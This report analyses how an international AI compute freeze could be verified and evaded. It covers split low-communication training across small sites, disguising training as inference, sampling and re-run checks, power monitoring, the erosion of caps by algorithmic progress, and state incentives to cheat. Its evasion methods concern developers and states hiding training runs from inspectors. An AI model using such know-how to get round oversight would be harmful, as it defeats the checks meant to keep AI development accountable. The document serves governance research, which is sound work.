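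US Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The bill proposed to require location checks on advanced AI chips for export, starting within 180 days of its becoming law, and to make exporters report signs that their chips had been diverted. Congress has also considered chip export controls as part of its annual defence bill. A US requirement for location checks would not cover the chips Huawei makes for the Chinese market. It could cover chips already in use only if they had a suitable key and their owners installed new software.

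## Can forbidden training be hidden or disguised?

A limit on chips limits training only if inspectors can tell what the chips are being used for. A developer could try to evade a freeze by splitting a training run among many clusters, each too small to need registration, or by running it in a monitored data centre and declaring it as inference.

### How developers can split a training run

In ordinary training, thousands of chips each process a different batch of data, and after every step they combine their results into one update of the model's parameters. This requires so much communication that modern data centres connect their machines at 400 gigabits per second or more. Chips in different cities, connected by household broadband, would be idle almost all the time, waiting for data.

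Low-communication training avoids most of the waiting. Each site trains its own copy of the model independently for many steps. The sites then exchange only the compressed net changes to their parameters, average those changes, and continue from the averaged model. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimates that this needs a connection speed of under 100 megabits per second, about a third of the average American household's download speed.

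The largest published run of this kind produced Covenant-72B, a model with 72.7 billion parameters, using 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about half of MIRI's proposed ceiling. The developers compressed the updates 146-fold with almost no loss of quality, and the chips spent 94.5 per cent of their time computing. The model performed about as well as Llama-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023. Split training therefore works at this size, but the evidence for much larger runs comes from calculation.

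### What a split run would cost

Rahman, who works at MIRI, estimated the cost of exceeding three existing or proposed limits while obeying MIRI's cluster rule, the strictest yet proposed. The estimate assumes that no site has more than 16 H100-equivalents, the sites communicate at 100 megabits per second, and the run can last up to about two years.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Rule that uses this limit | Cost of hardware | Ordinary training that would give an equally good model (FLOP) |
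|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | MIRI's proposed ban | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 10^26 | California's SB 53 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

The first figure is low because a single unregistered cluster could reach 10^24 FLOP in two to five years, so the run hardly needs splitting across sites. Reaching 10^26 FLOP is much harder because it would take about 75,000 H100-equivalents spread over thousands of sites. That is roughly a ninth of what smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025.

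Splitting also becomes less efficient as the number of sites grows. Copies of the model that train on different data drift apart, and averaging many of them wastes part of the work each site has done. Small sites also have little memory, so the developer has to train a smaller model than the compute would justify, on far more data than it can make good use of. Rahman multiplies the two losses:

useful compute = operations performed × fraction left after splitting × fraction left after the poor choice of model size

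For the 10^26 run, this gives 2.54 × 10^26 × 0.393 × 0.212, or about 2.1 × 10^25, so only about 8 per cent of the computation counts. Going from 10^25 to 10^26 costs more than 120 times as much, but improves the model only as much as a threefold increase in ordinary training would. Rahman points out that the measure undervalues these runs a little, because smaller models are cheaper to run and developers often overtrain them on purpose.

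It is therefore cheap to break a low ceiling this way but expensive to break a high one, at least when every site has to stay below 16 H100-equivalents. Proposals with a ceiling of 10^27 would probably allow much larger unregistered clusters, and Rahman finds that costs rise far less steeply when sites can be bigger.

The two-year limit comes from a formula for the longest training run worth doing:

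longest useful run = 1 / (growth in hardware efficiency + growth in software efficiency + growth in spending)

At today's growth rates, the longest useful training run is about four and a half months, because a longer run would be overtaken by one that started later with better chips, better methods and more money. Rahman assumes a treaty would cut yearly growth to 6 per cent for hardware, 50 per cent for software and 3 per cent for spending, which raises the limit to 740 days. A freeze would thus make slow, secret training more attractive by holding everyone else back. A six-month run would give informants less time to come forward than a 740-day run, but it would need at least four times as much hardware.

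All of these cost estimates depend on extrapolation. Rahman extrapolated the efficiency losses from experiments with models of up to 16 billion parameters and no more than 16 copies, going as much as 300-fold beyond them in model size and 250-fold in the number of copies. On more cautious assumptions about compression, a network of 2,000 sites would get only about half as much useful compute. Rahman also assumes that the developer has tens of trillions of pieces of good training text, more than anyone has collected from the open web. But the methods are improving. Rahman is confident that split training can pass the limits but regards the exact figures above 10^26 as very uncertain.

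### What would make splitting harder

MIRI's draft forbids splitting training across sites, but inspectors would still have to detect it. Monitoring internet traffic would help little, because most traffic is encrypted and each site would send no more data than an ordinary home. Limiting connections to 10 megabits per second would be more effective, raising the cost of reaching 10^25 FLOP from $31 million to $2.8 billion. But governments would have to impose that limit on everybody, and Rahman doesn't recommend it.

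Rahman does recommend changing MIRI's definition of a cluster. The present limit of 16 H100-equivalents covers only speed, and some chips combine modest speed with a lot of memory, so a small cluster of them can hold a large model. He would also require registration of any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. He estimates that this would force a violator to run about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality, and would raise the cost of reaching 10^25 FLOP by about half. Ordinary research workstations would still fall below the limit.

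Splitting training across more sites would require more purchases and more people, any of which might expose the project. A registry of chips is especially useful here because split training needs more hardware than ordinary training. Financial investigators could look for companies that buy AI chips in many small lots, much as banks look for customers who break up deposits to avoid reporting rules. Installing and repairing hardware at thousands of sites would also take a large workforce, and rewards might persuade some of those workers to report the project. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalty, and the US Senate has passed a bill to offer similar rewards for reports of chip smuggling.

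These measures would work much better against a company than against a government. Rahman rates both whistleblower programmes and chip registries with location checks as highly effective against private groups. He rates no measure above "medium" against a government, and whistleblower programmes only "low", because a government can buy chips in secret and punish those who talk.

A developer could also split a training run by renting computing power from several cloud companies. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a calculation that a developer could have divided the training of BLOOM, an open model from 2022, into 58 jobs of 10^22 FLOP each. Spread over several companies, each job might have looked ordinary. The companies could detect the split only by comparing their customer records, which they don't normally do.

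### Links and power in a monitored data centre

Inspectors at a known data centre have to confirm that the operator has described the declared work accurately, that the rules allow it, and that the chips are doing nothing else. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem in roughly this way. The inspectors may work for a rival power, so the operator will also want to keep its models, code and customer data secret from them.

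The simplest check relies on inference needing much less communication than training. The online essay *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates that a rack of about 100 H100-equivalents receives only about 20 kilobytes of text per second when it serves customers. Inspectors could therefore disconnect the fast cables between racks and cap the remaining links at, say, 100 kilobytes per second. Sending one full update for a trillion-parameter model, stored at four bytes per parameter, would then take about 15 months, or about three days if the operator could compress it as tightly as Covenant-72B's updates.

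The methods that help small clusters cooperate would therefore weaken this check too, though nobody has published a test with thousands of racks on such slow links. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* describes a design that sends each customer's request to a randomly chosen group of chips, which would also make it harder for the groups to work on one task. The design has the advantage that inspectors never need to read the traffic, but a service that generates video would need much faster links than one that answers in text.

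Inspectors could also measure electricity use. Training repeats the same steps, which gives its power use a rhythm that inference lacks. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a simulated data centre whose operator tries to hide this rhythm from a program that reads a power meter outside the chips. Longer runs would give inspectors more chances to detect training, but a disguise that works once may well keep working. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) later reported measurements from a real Nvidia H200 chip, but this is still far from a test in a data centre whose owner is trying to cheat.

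### Re-running a sample of the work

A stronger check is to repeat some of the declared work and see whether it gives the same result. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI draft by Cankaya, describes how two rival states might do this without trusting each other's computers.

Devices called network taps would copy everything that enters or leaves a group of chips and turn it into short codes called hashes. A hash identifies a piece of data without revealing it, and nobody can practically construct different data with the same hash. The inspectors would receive only the hashes, while the operator kept the data. Later the inspectors would pick some hashes at random, and the operator would have to supply the matching data to a sealed room inside the data centre. Three computers in the room, one trusted by the operator, one by the inspectors and one by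 a third party, would each repeat the chips' calculation. Nothing could leave the room except a verdict on which all three computers agreed.

The arithmetic of sampling favours the inspectors. If they check one job in n, each false job has a 1/n chance of exposure, so about n false jobs will pass before the inspectors can expect to catch one. The chance that k false jobs all escape is:

(1 − 1/n)^k ≈ e^(−k/n)

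After n false jobs, the operator still has a 37 per cent chance of having escaped. After 3n, the chance is 5 per cent.

Cankaya's example is a company with 200,000 chips that answers 17 billion requests a day. If inspectors check 11,000 of them, or about one in 1.6 million, an operator could expect to run about 1.6 million false jobs before one is caught, and nearly 5 million before the chance of being caught reaches 95 per cent. Suppose each false job trains a 100-billion-parameter model on 1,000 tokens. At six FLOP per parameter per token, each job uses 6 × 10^14 FLOP, and 5 million jobs use 3 × 10^21, or 0.3 per cent of MIRI's ceiling of 10^24. Inspectors would therefore almost certainly expose the training run long before it reached the limit.

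This result assumes that every job is small, that the taps record all the work and that rerunning a falsely declared job always exposes it. If an operator could declare a month of computing as one job, checking one job in a million would be nearly useless.

Reuter and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, propose a way to verify that a data centre runs only small jobs. Inference divides into small, independent jobs, because anyone with the finished model can reproduce an answer from the question alone. Frontier training doesn't, because each step starts from parameters that all the earlier steps have changed. A question of a million pieces of text fills a few megabytes, whereas the parameters and working data for training a trillion-parameter model fill about 10 terabytes, millions of times as much. The proposed tests would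 check that every job stays within limits on its input, output and compute, without requiring the operator to reveal what the job contains. Reuter and colleagues argue that no data centre could pass while carrying out a frontier training run, even with methods designed to fool the tests. If the argument survives attempts to break it, inspectors would no longer need to recognise every possible training method.

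When inspectors re-run a computation, the result also has to match the original exactly, because an operator could hide messages in any small differences they tolerated. But AI chips round their results, so doing the same operations in a different order can change the last digits. Cankaya argues in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) that a re-run can reproduce the original bit for bit if the inspectors know details such as the type of chip, the software versions and how many requests the chip handled together. He has demonstrated this on a small model, with software he has not yet optimized for speed.

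Taps do not detect work whose results stay inside the machines. To find such work, inspectors could compare the amount of declared work with the amount the chips could have done in that time. They could also periodically make the operator overwrite all memory with random data and prove that nothing else remains. Overwriting takes tens of minutes for a rack's working memory and hours for its storage drives, and the rack serves no customers during that time.

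A check might fail because of cheating, a software fault or a stray error in memory. If inspectors treated every failure as a violation, the agreement would soon collapse, but if they excused too many, cheats would blame the equipment. Cankaya wants the parties to test the system for typical errors and agree beforehand how to investigate failures.

Secrets would be most at risk in the sealed room, because the inspectors' own computer there would handle the operator's models and customer data. Cankaya thinks engineers could keep covert leaks from a data centre below a few kilobits per second. At one kilobit per second, stealing a trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter would take about 250 years, but stealing a ten-kilobyte description of a new training method would take 80 seconds. The room would therefore need much tighter protection than the rest of the site.

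### Proofs that reveal almost nothing

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need for the sealed room. It lets an operator prove mathematically that a particular model produced a particular answer without revealing the model's parameters. Inspectors can check the proof on their own computers.

The drawback is that a proof takes far longer to produce than the calculation it verifies. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on one chip to prove a single calculation by a 13-billion-parameter model, which the chip could have done in under a second. Random sampling reduces this burden by limiting how many proofs are needed. In the example above, 100 of the company's 200,000 chips could produce the 11,000 proofs a day. For a model 100 times larger, he estimates that the same number of proofs would take 1,000 chips, half a per cent of the total, though this extends a trend measured on much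 smaller models. Most of these proof systems also reveal the model's general design and use whole-number arithmetic that doesn't quite match the arithmetic AI chips do.

Proofs about inference would not help verify the training that a treaty permits. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would have to confirm that an approved run used the declared code and stayed below 10^24 FLOP. Developers could save copies of the model during training so that inspectors can repeat short stretches between them. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) argue in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that zero-knowledge proofs could cover whole training runs, though most analysts consider this impractical. Peigné and colleagues also write that no technical check on training exists yet, so today's compute thresholds depend on what companies report.

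### Why reinforcement learning blurs the line

Most of these checks are meant to show that a data centre is only running inference, but reinforcement learning makes that less reassuring. In this later stage of training, a model practises tasks, and generating its attempts is itself inference and uses most of the compute. A monitored data centre could therefore perform most of the computation for a training run while a much smaller hidden cluster calculated the updates to the model.

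Re-running the work should help, because the model making the attempts changes as it trains, so its answers would not match those of the declared model. But prototypes still leave a small share of the output unexplained. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* therefore concludes that they would hardly slow training at all. Its author thinks any one of three improvements would probably make training impractical with current methods and gain at least a year: accounting for more than 95 per cent of the chips' computation or memory, wiping memory every few minutes, or making the re-runs far more precise. Nobody had demonstrated any of these to the required standard when the essay first appeared, but in a later, more hopeful note the author expected prototypes of some within months. The author would not rely on even these improvements if AI systems could quickly invent new training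 methods.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board was more confident in 2025, judging that inspectors could verify, immediately or soon, how compute is split between training and inference. Both views could be right, because measuring the split is easier than showing that none of the inference feeds a secret training run.

Reinforcement learning also makes it hard to define what counts as training. MIRI's draft caps post-training at 10^23 FLOP. Most of the compute in reinforcement learning would escape that cap if it left out the model's attempts at problems. But if the cap included them, inspectors would have to trace whether each answer was used for training, even in ordinary customer conversations that a company might decide to train on months later. And as Ansari points out, developers can get more out of a finished model without further training by giving it more compute for each answer.

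### How soon inspectors could use these checks

Ansari reviewed 20 mechanisms for controlling AI hardware and found that the ones a treaty most needs are the least developed. Inspectors could already visit sites, read cloud companies' billing records and roughly monitor power use. Chip registries and software location checks were nearly ready. Reliable on-chip operation counters, proofs of training and remote off-switches all needed research and development, and chips with built-in limits on their connections were speculative.

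| Check inside a data centre | Stage in 2026 | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Visits by inspectors | usable now | whatever the inspectors see |
| Limits on data links | feasible within about a year, by one estimate | almost nothing |
| Power measurements | simulations and tests on a single chip | little about the content |
| Re-running a sample | pilot on one rack | training methods and customer data, if the sealed room leaks |
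| Zero-knowledge proofs of inference | working but slow, on fairly small models | usually the model's general design |
| Tests for small, independent pieces | published design | little, if it works as intended |
| Operation counters inside chips | no working prototype of a secure version | depends on the design |

Some of this work has begun to move from paper to hardware. Amodo Design, an engineering firm, is building a pilot that combines network taps and re-running on a rack of H200 chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Lucid Computing, a start-up, is running H100 servers that a government-funded team tries to cheat, and the team publishes the failures as well as the successes. Both firms want governments to buy such systems, so the published failures will be better evidence than the firms' own forecasts.

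Checks built into chips will take longest. Ansari cites an estimate that they need 18 months to four years of development, then another four years to reach enough chips. Counting from his April 2026 review, that means late 2031 at the earliest. A government with a good laboratory could still break into individual chips, but not thousands one by one, so he worries more that someone would plant a flaw during manufacture. He would settle for chips that show evidence of tampering, like the seals nuclear inspectors use.

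Baker and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about timing. They describe six largely independent layers of verification: security features in chips, network taps, power meters and other sensors, whistleblowers, staff interviews, and national intelligence. Each could in principle verify compliance by itself, but they expect the layers that depend on chips, taps and sensors to remain evadable until engineers make substantial progress, while those that depend on people need little new technology. Harack and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, argue that early research would make a future agreement cheaper and less of a risk to the parties' secrets.

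Baker and colleagues designed their layers for operations that use thousands of AI chips for months, which suits a ceiling of 10^26 or 10^27 FLOP. Under MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, about 80 H100s could exceed it in a year, so inspectors would have to extend the same checks to far smaller sites.

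## How fast would better algorithms undo a cap?

Even perfect inspection would not keep a fixed compute limit as strict as it was at the start, because methods and data keep improving. Researchers usually express this algorithmic progress as a yearly factor. If the factor is three, a model that takes 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train today will take 10^24 next year. With a yearly factor of g, a training run t years from now is worth:

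equivalent compute today = compute used × g^t

If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after five years a training run at MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would produce a model as capable as one trained with about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP today. At a sixfold annual gain, the equivalent would be about 7.8 × 10^27 FLOP, well above the highest ceiling anyone has proposed.

### How researchers measure the rate

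The simplest way to measure algorithmic progress is to pick an old result and see how much computing it now takes to reproduce. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, counted the operations needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012. By 2019 the number had fallen 44-fold, or about 1.7-fold a year.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to pre-train a language model to a given level of performance fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. MIRI's treaty team uses the same rate. The estimate leaves out post-training, which has since become a major source of improvement.

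Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the rate at about sixfold. Tests of AI models soon become too easy to be useful, so they combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. They then compared models of different sizes from the same family, built with the same methods and data, to see how much compute alone adds. They credited the rest of the improvement at the frontier to better algorithms and data:

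capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

Here k is the gain from compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. They found that k was 0.168 and that b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of:

e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The uncertainty ranges from no progress to fiftyfold progress a year, mainly because only three model families were available for estimating k. Meta's Llama 2 models imply about fourfold progress a year, and its Llama 3.1 models imply about twentyfold.

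A violator might only want to reproduce what someone else has already built, and the compute needed for that falls faster. The online essay *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* tracks the least training compute that has reached a given test score. Between 2023 and 2025 that amount fell 16-fold a year by one way of averaging and nearly 60-fold by another. The essay forecast a fall of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200. One critic objected that newer models are better tuned to the tests, and that many use extra compute when they answer, which training figures leave out. But the critic agreed that threefold a year was too low.

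Developers can catch up quickly partly because they can train a small model on a stronger one's answers (distillation). Under a freeze, nobody could legally train a model stronger than today's best for others to copy. The fastest rates would therefore apply to reproducing today's best models, not to surpassing them.

At the other extreme, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a sceptical essay, puts progress in the core learning methods since 2018 at only about 30 per cent a year. It attributes much of the measured progress to better data, distillation and the switch to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. That switch happened once, but its advantage grows with the size of the training run, so it looks like continuing progress. The essay's author admits having no experience of training language models.

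The same essay compares OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, with nanochat, a small model that matches it but costs $73 to train instead of about $43,000. The author attributes about a sixfold reduction in cost to cheaper hardware. The remaining hundredfold reduction over seven years is a little under twofold a year. This figure includes gains from better data, which weaken a cap just as much as better algorithms do, so it is more relevant here than the 30 per cent.

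### Smaller sites to find

If governments lowered the ceiling to keep pace with better algorithms, the sites inspectors had to find would shrink quickly. The table shows how many H100s could match, in one year, what a run at the original ceiling produces today, assuming the chips run at 40 per cent of peak speed.

| Years after the start | 10^24 ceiling, threefold progress | 10^24 ceiling, sixfold progress | 10^27 ceiling, threefold progress | 10^27 ceiling, sixfold progress |
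|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 80 | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| 1 | 27 | 13 | 27,000 | 13,000 |
| 3 | 3 | less than 1 | 3,000 | 370 |
| 5 | less than 1 | less than 1 | 330 | 10 |

With a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP, the sites needed to match a run that uses the full allowance today would become too small for satellites to find reliably (below about 10,000 chips) in less than two years if algorithms became three times as efficient each year, and in about 14 months if they became six times as efficient. With MIRI's ceiling, a single H100 could match a run that uses that full allowance today after five years of progress, taking about four months at the slower rate or four days at the faster one.

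Figures from Anthropic suggest that a high ceiling would already permit very capable models. In December 2026 Kaplan wrote that most of the recent gains in capability had come from algorithmic progress. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set new records, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). A ceiling of 10^27 FLOP would have been at least ten times what any of those models needed. About 8,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in a year, and satellites might not detect a site of that size. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a run at MIRI's ceiling would match today's run of 10^26 FLOP after about four years. With sixfold yearly gains, it would take about two and a half years.

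In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure bad news for any agreement that relies on verifying compute. Plan A is especially vulnerable because its rule that companies publish their research assumes that governments monitor every cluster large enough to use it. Another user replied that Anthropic's strongest models probably took more than 10^26, and guessed 3 × 10^26 for one of them. The higher figure would help if only the strongest models are dangerous, but at sixfold progress a year, better algorithms would make up for a threefold difference in compute in about seven months.

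### Would a freeze slow the research too?

All these calculations assume that algorithms keep improving at the same speed. Supporters of a cap can reply that researchers need large experiments to find better algorithms, so a freeze would slow that improvement too.

There is some evidence that a cap would also slow progress in algorithms. Many ideas that work in small tests fail in larger ones, and some of the most valuable advances help mainly in large runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. "Mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the model for each piece of text, might make training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP but four times as efficient at 10^25. If real advances behave this way, some of the progress that researchers have measured came from the growth of training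 runs and would stop if the runs stopped growing.

Davidson thinks this effect is small, because AI companies probably measure their progress every few months and their runs don't grow much in that time. But he is considering a case where compute stays at its present level. MIRI's ceiling would limit legal runs to far less compute than that, and some recent advances might help much less at that scale.

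However, there is evidence that many advances need little compute. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites work by Peter Barnett, Scher's colleague at MIRI, who examined the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of those innovations took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop, or roughly 10^21 FLOP. Eight H100s could do that much work in less than four days. MIRI's draft would let anyone keep twice as many chips unregistered, and it would require approval only for runs ten times as large.

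Under a cap on single runs, a company with a million H100s could still do about 12 million experiments a year of 10^21 FLOP each, but it would lose the large tests that show which ideas are worth keeping.

Nobody has settled how much a shortage of compute would slow AI research. Scher reports that published analyses disagree. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Ho and Whitfill argued in November 2025 that the data behind the debate are less reliable than most people realise. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If he is right, capping a company's total research compute, as the supporters of pacing propose, might slow algorithmic progress more than capping its largest run.

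### When AI does the research

A training cap would leave existing models running, and they already do part of the AI research. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The company reported in June, in *When AI builds itself*, that its engineers were producing eight times as much code per quarter as they had between 2021 and 2025. It also said that AI could not yet design and build its own successor without people.

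A larger share of the work doesn't necessarily mean faster progress. The evaluation group METR examined this in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR thought much of it had several plausible interpretations. Radar Digital reports that METR also estimates OpenAI's pre-training loss has fallen four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. Broader measures of capability did not show a matching speedup.

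Anthropic's models began to improve about twice as fast in late 2025, when AI agents were becoming useful for research. The blogger nostalgebraist suggests in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the speedup may have come from models that reason at length before they answer, rather than from agents. OpenAI's models had sped up by a similar amount in 2024, when OpenAI had just introduced such models and agents were still too weak to help much. Anthropic may have got the same benefit later.

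If AI begins to drive the research, a training cap will be much weaker. A company could run thousands of copies of an existing model to suggest ideas and write code, all of which counts as inference, and then test the ideas in small experiments. The copies would still have to share chips for the tests, and they might be hard to coordinate. In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, Phil Trammell argued that the difficulty of dividing up work and recombining the results could hold back even millions of virtual researchers.

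Secret projects would benefit too. They now need chips and skilled researchers, who are rare and might reveal the project. Scher points out that with a sufficiently capable model, they would need only the chips.

### Banning the research

For these reasons, MIRI would restrict research as well as compute. Scher and colleagues expect that even before an agreement takes effect, better methods will make models trained at the compute ceiling they propose more capable, perhaps much more.

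A ban might slow further improvement a great deal. If frontier research became a crime, Scher expects the effort put into it to fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level, though he calls this speculative. In estimating the cost of split training, Rahman assumed that methods would still improve by 50 per cent a year under a treaty. At that rate, it would take about 11 years before a run of 10^24 FLOP could match a run of 10^26 FLOP today, compared with the two and a half to four years calculated above.

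The gain depends on whether governments can tell that other countries are obeying. Scher lists 28 measures that might help, without deciding exactly which research to ban. Several need no new technology, such as protected channels for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers and ordinary intelligence work. He thinks whistleblowers and intelligence would be the best ways to expose a secret project. The number of people to watch is manageable, probably in the tens of thousands. Companies could also require several employees to sign statements that no banned work is under way, which would take little effort but would not stop a competent cheat.

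For companies that declare themselves, Scher prefers automated checks. An AI system would read their code, their experiment records and what their models are asked to do, and alert a human inspector only when something looked like banned research. This would protect trade secrets better than having foreign inspectors read everything. The inspectors would still need proof that all the work had gone through the check and that nobody had tricked the AI.

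Inspectors could also examine each approved training run for methods that nobody had used before. A secret project might test its ideas on a few hidden chips, but it would want a large cluster to make full use of those ideas, and most large clusters would be monitored. This check seems particularly valuable because it could catch methods that came from research the inspectors had missed. It would fail if the project had enough hidden chips to do the full training run in secret.

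Sudden improvements in a company's models would be another warning. In simulations, Ho and colleagues' method for measuring capability could detect a doubling in the speed of progress within two to three months. It also raised an alarm in 38 per cent of simulations where nothing had changed, so inspectors could treat an alarm only as a reason to investigate.

Other measures are far more intrusive. Governments could monitor researchers' work computers, make them work in secure rooms without personal phones, review their papers before publication, or run sting operations. They could also use lie detectors, as the CIA does with its staff, although scientists have not established that these screen people reliably. In the United States, nuclear weapon designs are already secret by default. But AI researchers share much of their code openly, and such rules would change how the field works. Scher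 warns that governments could use some of these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

Even with all 28 measures, some research would stay hidden. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of about eight H100s in the world. Inspectors would also struggle to identify banned improvements in training data, partly because these are hard to define. And a useful new algorithm may be small enough to pass on in conversation. Scher is unsure how easy it would be to verify a ban.

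He also suggests preventing companies from building models that can do AI research, for example by limiting code to 5 per cent of the training data. That would have been easier a few years ago, because companies would now also have to keep the capable models they already own from being stolen. Scher doubts that their security could withstand a determined state.

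## Would states join, obey and punish violators?

Inspectors can only report violations. Governments would have to want a freeze enough to join it, stay in when a rival seemed to be gaining an advantage, and punish violators even when doing so harmed their own interests. The United States and China matter most, because a freeze could not work without both and nobody could easily force either to comply.

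### The temptation to cheat

The table gives invented scores for two rivals that have both promised to freeze. Higher is better, and the American score comes first in each cell.

| | China complies | China cheats |
|---|---|---|
| US complies | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| US cheats | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If neither country can see what the other is doing, they face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each scores higher by cheating whatever the other does. The United States scores 5 by cheating instead of 3 by complying if China complies, and 1 instead of 0 if China cheats. China faces the same choice, so both cheat and score 1, although both would prefer the 3 they would each get if both complied.

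Now suppose inspectors have a probability d of catching a cheat early enough for the other country to restart its own programme, which leaves both with 1. Cheating on a partner who complies is then worth:

5 × (1 − d) + 1 × d = 5 − 4d

That is less than 3 once d exceeds 50 per cent, and sanctions would lower the threshold further.

Even so, a country that expects its rival to cheat may prefer to cheat too. If cheating has an 80 per cent chance of being detected, the United States does better by complying as long as it thinks the chance that China will comply is at least about 14 per cent. If being overtaken would be a disaster, scored at −20 instead of 0, the threshold rises to 78 per cent. Raising the detection rate to 95 per cent would lower it to 37 per cent.

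The larger the payoff from cheating, the higher the chance of detection must also be to deter it. If secretly building superintelligence first were worth 20 instead of 5, the chance of detection would have to exceed 89 per cent to deter a state from cheating.

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a milder agreement, in which both countries would declare their large training runs and let in monitors. He thinks they might accept it if neither expected a small lead to last. But if a lead could become permanent and decisive, the leading country would have no reason to join.

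Some writers think Americans exaggerate the danger of being overtaken by China. *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* (Vagle, 2026) argues that people who expect China to win if the United States slows down misjudge what Beijing can do. *America First*, by the blogger mtslive, asks whether the United States, as the only country able to produce a frontier model, could slow down alone. A secure lead would make slowing down less frightening, but it would also give Washington more to lose from a treaty that held both countries to the same limit.

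### Inspections give away secrets

If detection is so valuable, rivals ought to agree to thorough inspections, but they rarely do. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain this with a model in which one state may arm in secret while another watches. A deal can hold if:

δ × [λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ δ × λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two states save by avoiding an arms race or war. G is what the cheat gains from the new weapons, compared with being caught, and k is the cost of the effort. δ discounts future gains and losses. The left side is the expected punishment, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

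In the model, success counts as a form of detection, because the other state sees the new weapon and can then respond. With superintelligence, that might be too late. If so, the lone λ inside the brackets would drop out, and inspectors would have to catch the project while it was still under way.

Closer monitoring raises τ, but it also reveals the inspected state's weaknesses to its rival. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections even when it had nothing to hide, because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Inspectors therefore never fully reassured the world, which contributed to the 2003 invasion. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses. The most successful agreement of that period covered only large warships, which spies could count without anyone's permission.

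The same problem affected the 1963 nuclear test ban talks. Daley recounts that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year while Washington wanted seven. Neither number came from seismologists, who could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. The treaty that followed did not cover underground tests, which would have required inspectors.

The risk of exposing secrets to inspectors is another argument for a high ceiling on training. Satellites can find the largest data centres, much as spies found battleships, but enforcing a limit of 16 H100-equivalents would require inspectors almost everywhere. Those inspectors would learn about training methods and military uses of AI, and an attacker could use a full list of data centres to choose targets. Daley adds that better AI would help inspectors detect violations but also help them infer secrets they were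 not meant to learn.

### Can monitoring supply the will?

Friedman criticizes Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposed joint slowdown, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. He objects that monitoring can show whether a state has broken a promise but cannot give it a reason to keep one. He argues that states that fear the same disaster would still have to agree on who keeps the lead, who sets the limits and who inspects military sites. Plan A would attract Beijing by giving Chinese companies access to algorithms and time to catch up, but Washington would probably refuse those terms. Beijing would regard a deal that preserved a large American lead as containment.

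Friedman reports that Plan A's writers individually give it a 3 to 15 per cent chance of happening, and estimate a 48 per cent chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* makes a related point about nuclear talks, that both sides must be open to some deal before it is worth designing the enforcement.

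The best reply comes from *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (AI Frontiers, 2026), which argues that the United States and China each have a selfish reason to restrain the other, because mass unemployment, AI-assisted terrorism and runaway AI agents would hurt both countries wherever they began. The essay proposes placing American and Chinese inspectors inside every frontier company to question staff and read code, messages and records of chip use. Companies already keep most of these records, so inspections could start without new technology. The essay accepts that inspections would expose trade secrets, but argues that determined states can steal most of them anyway.

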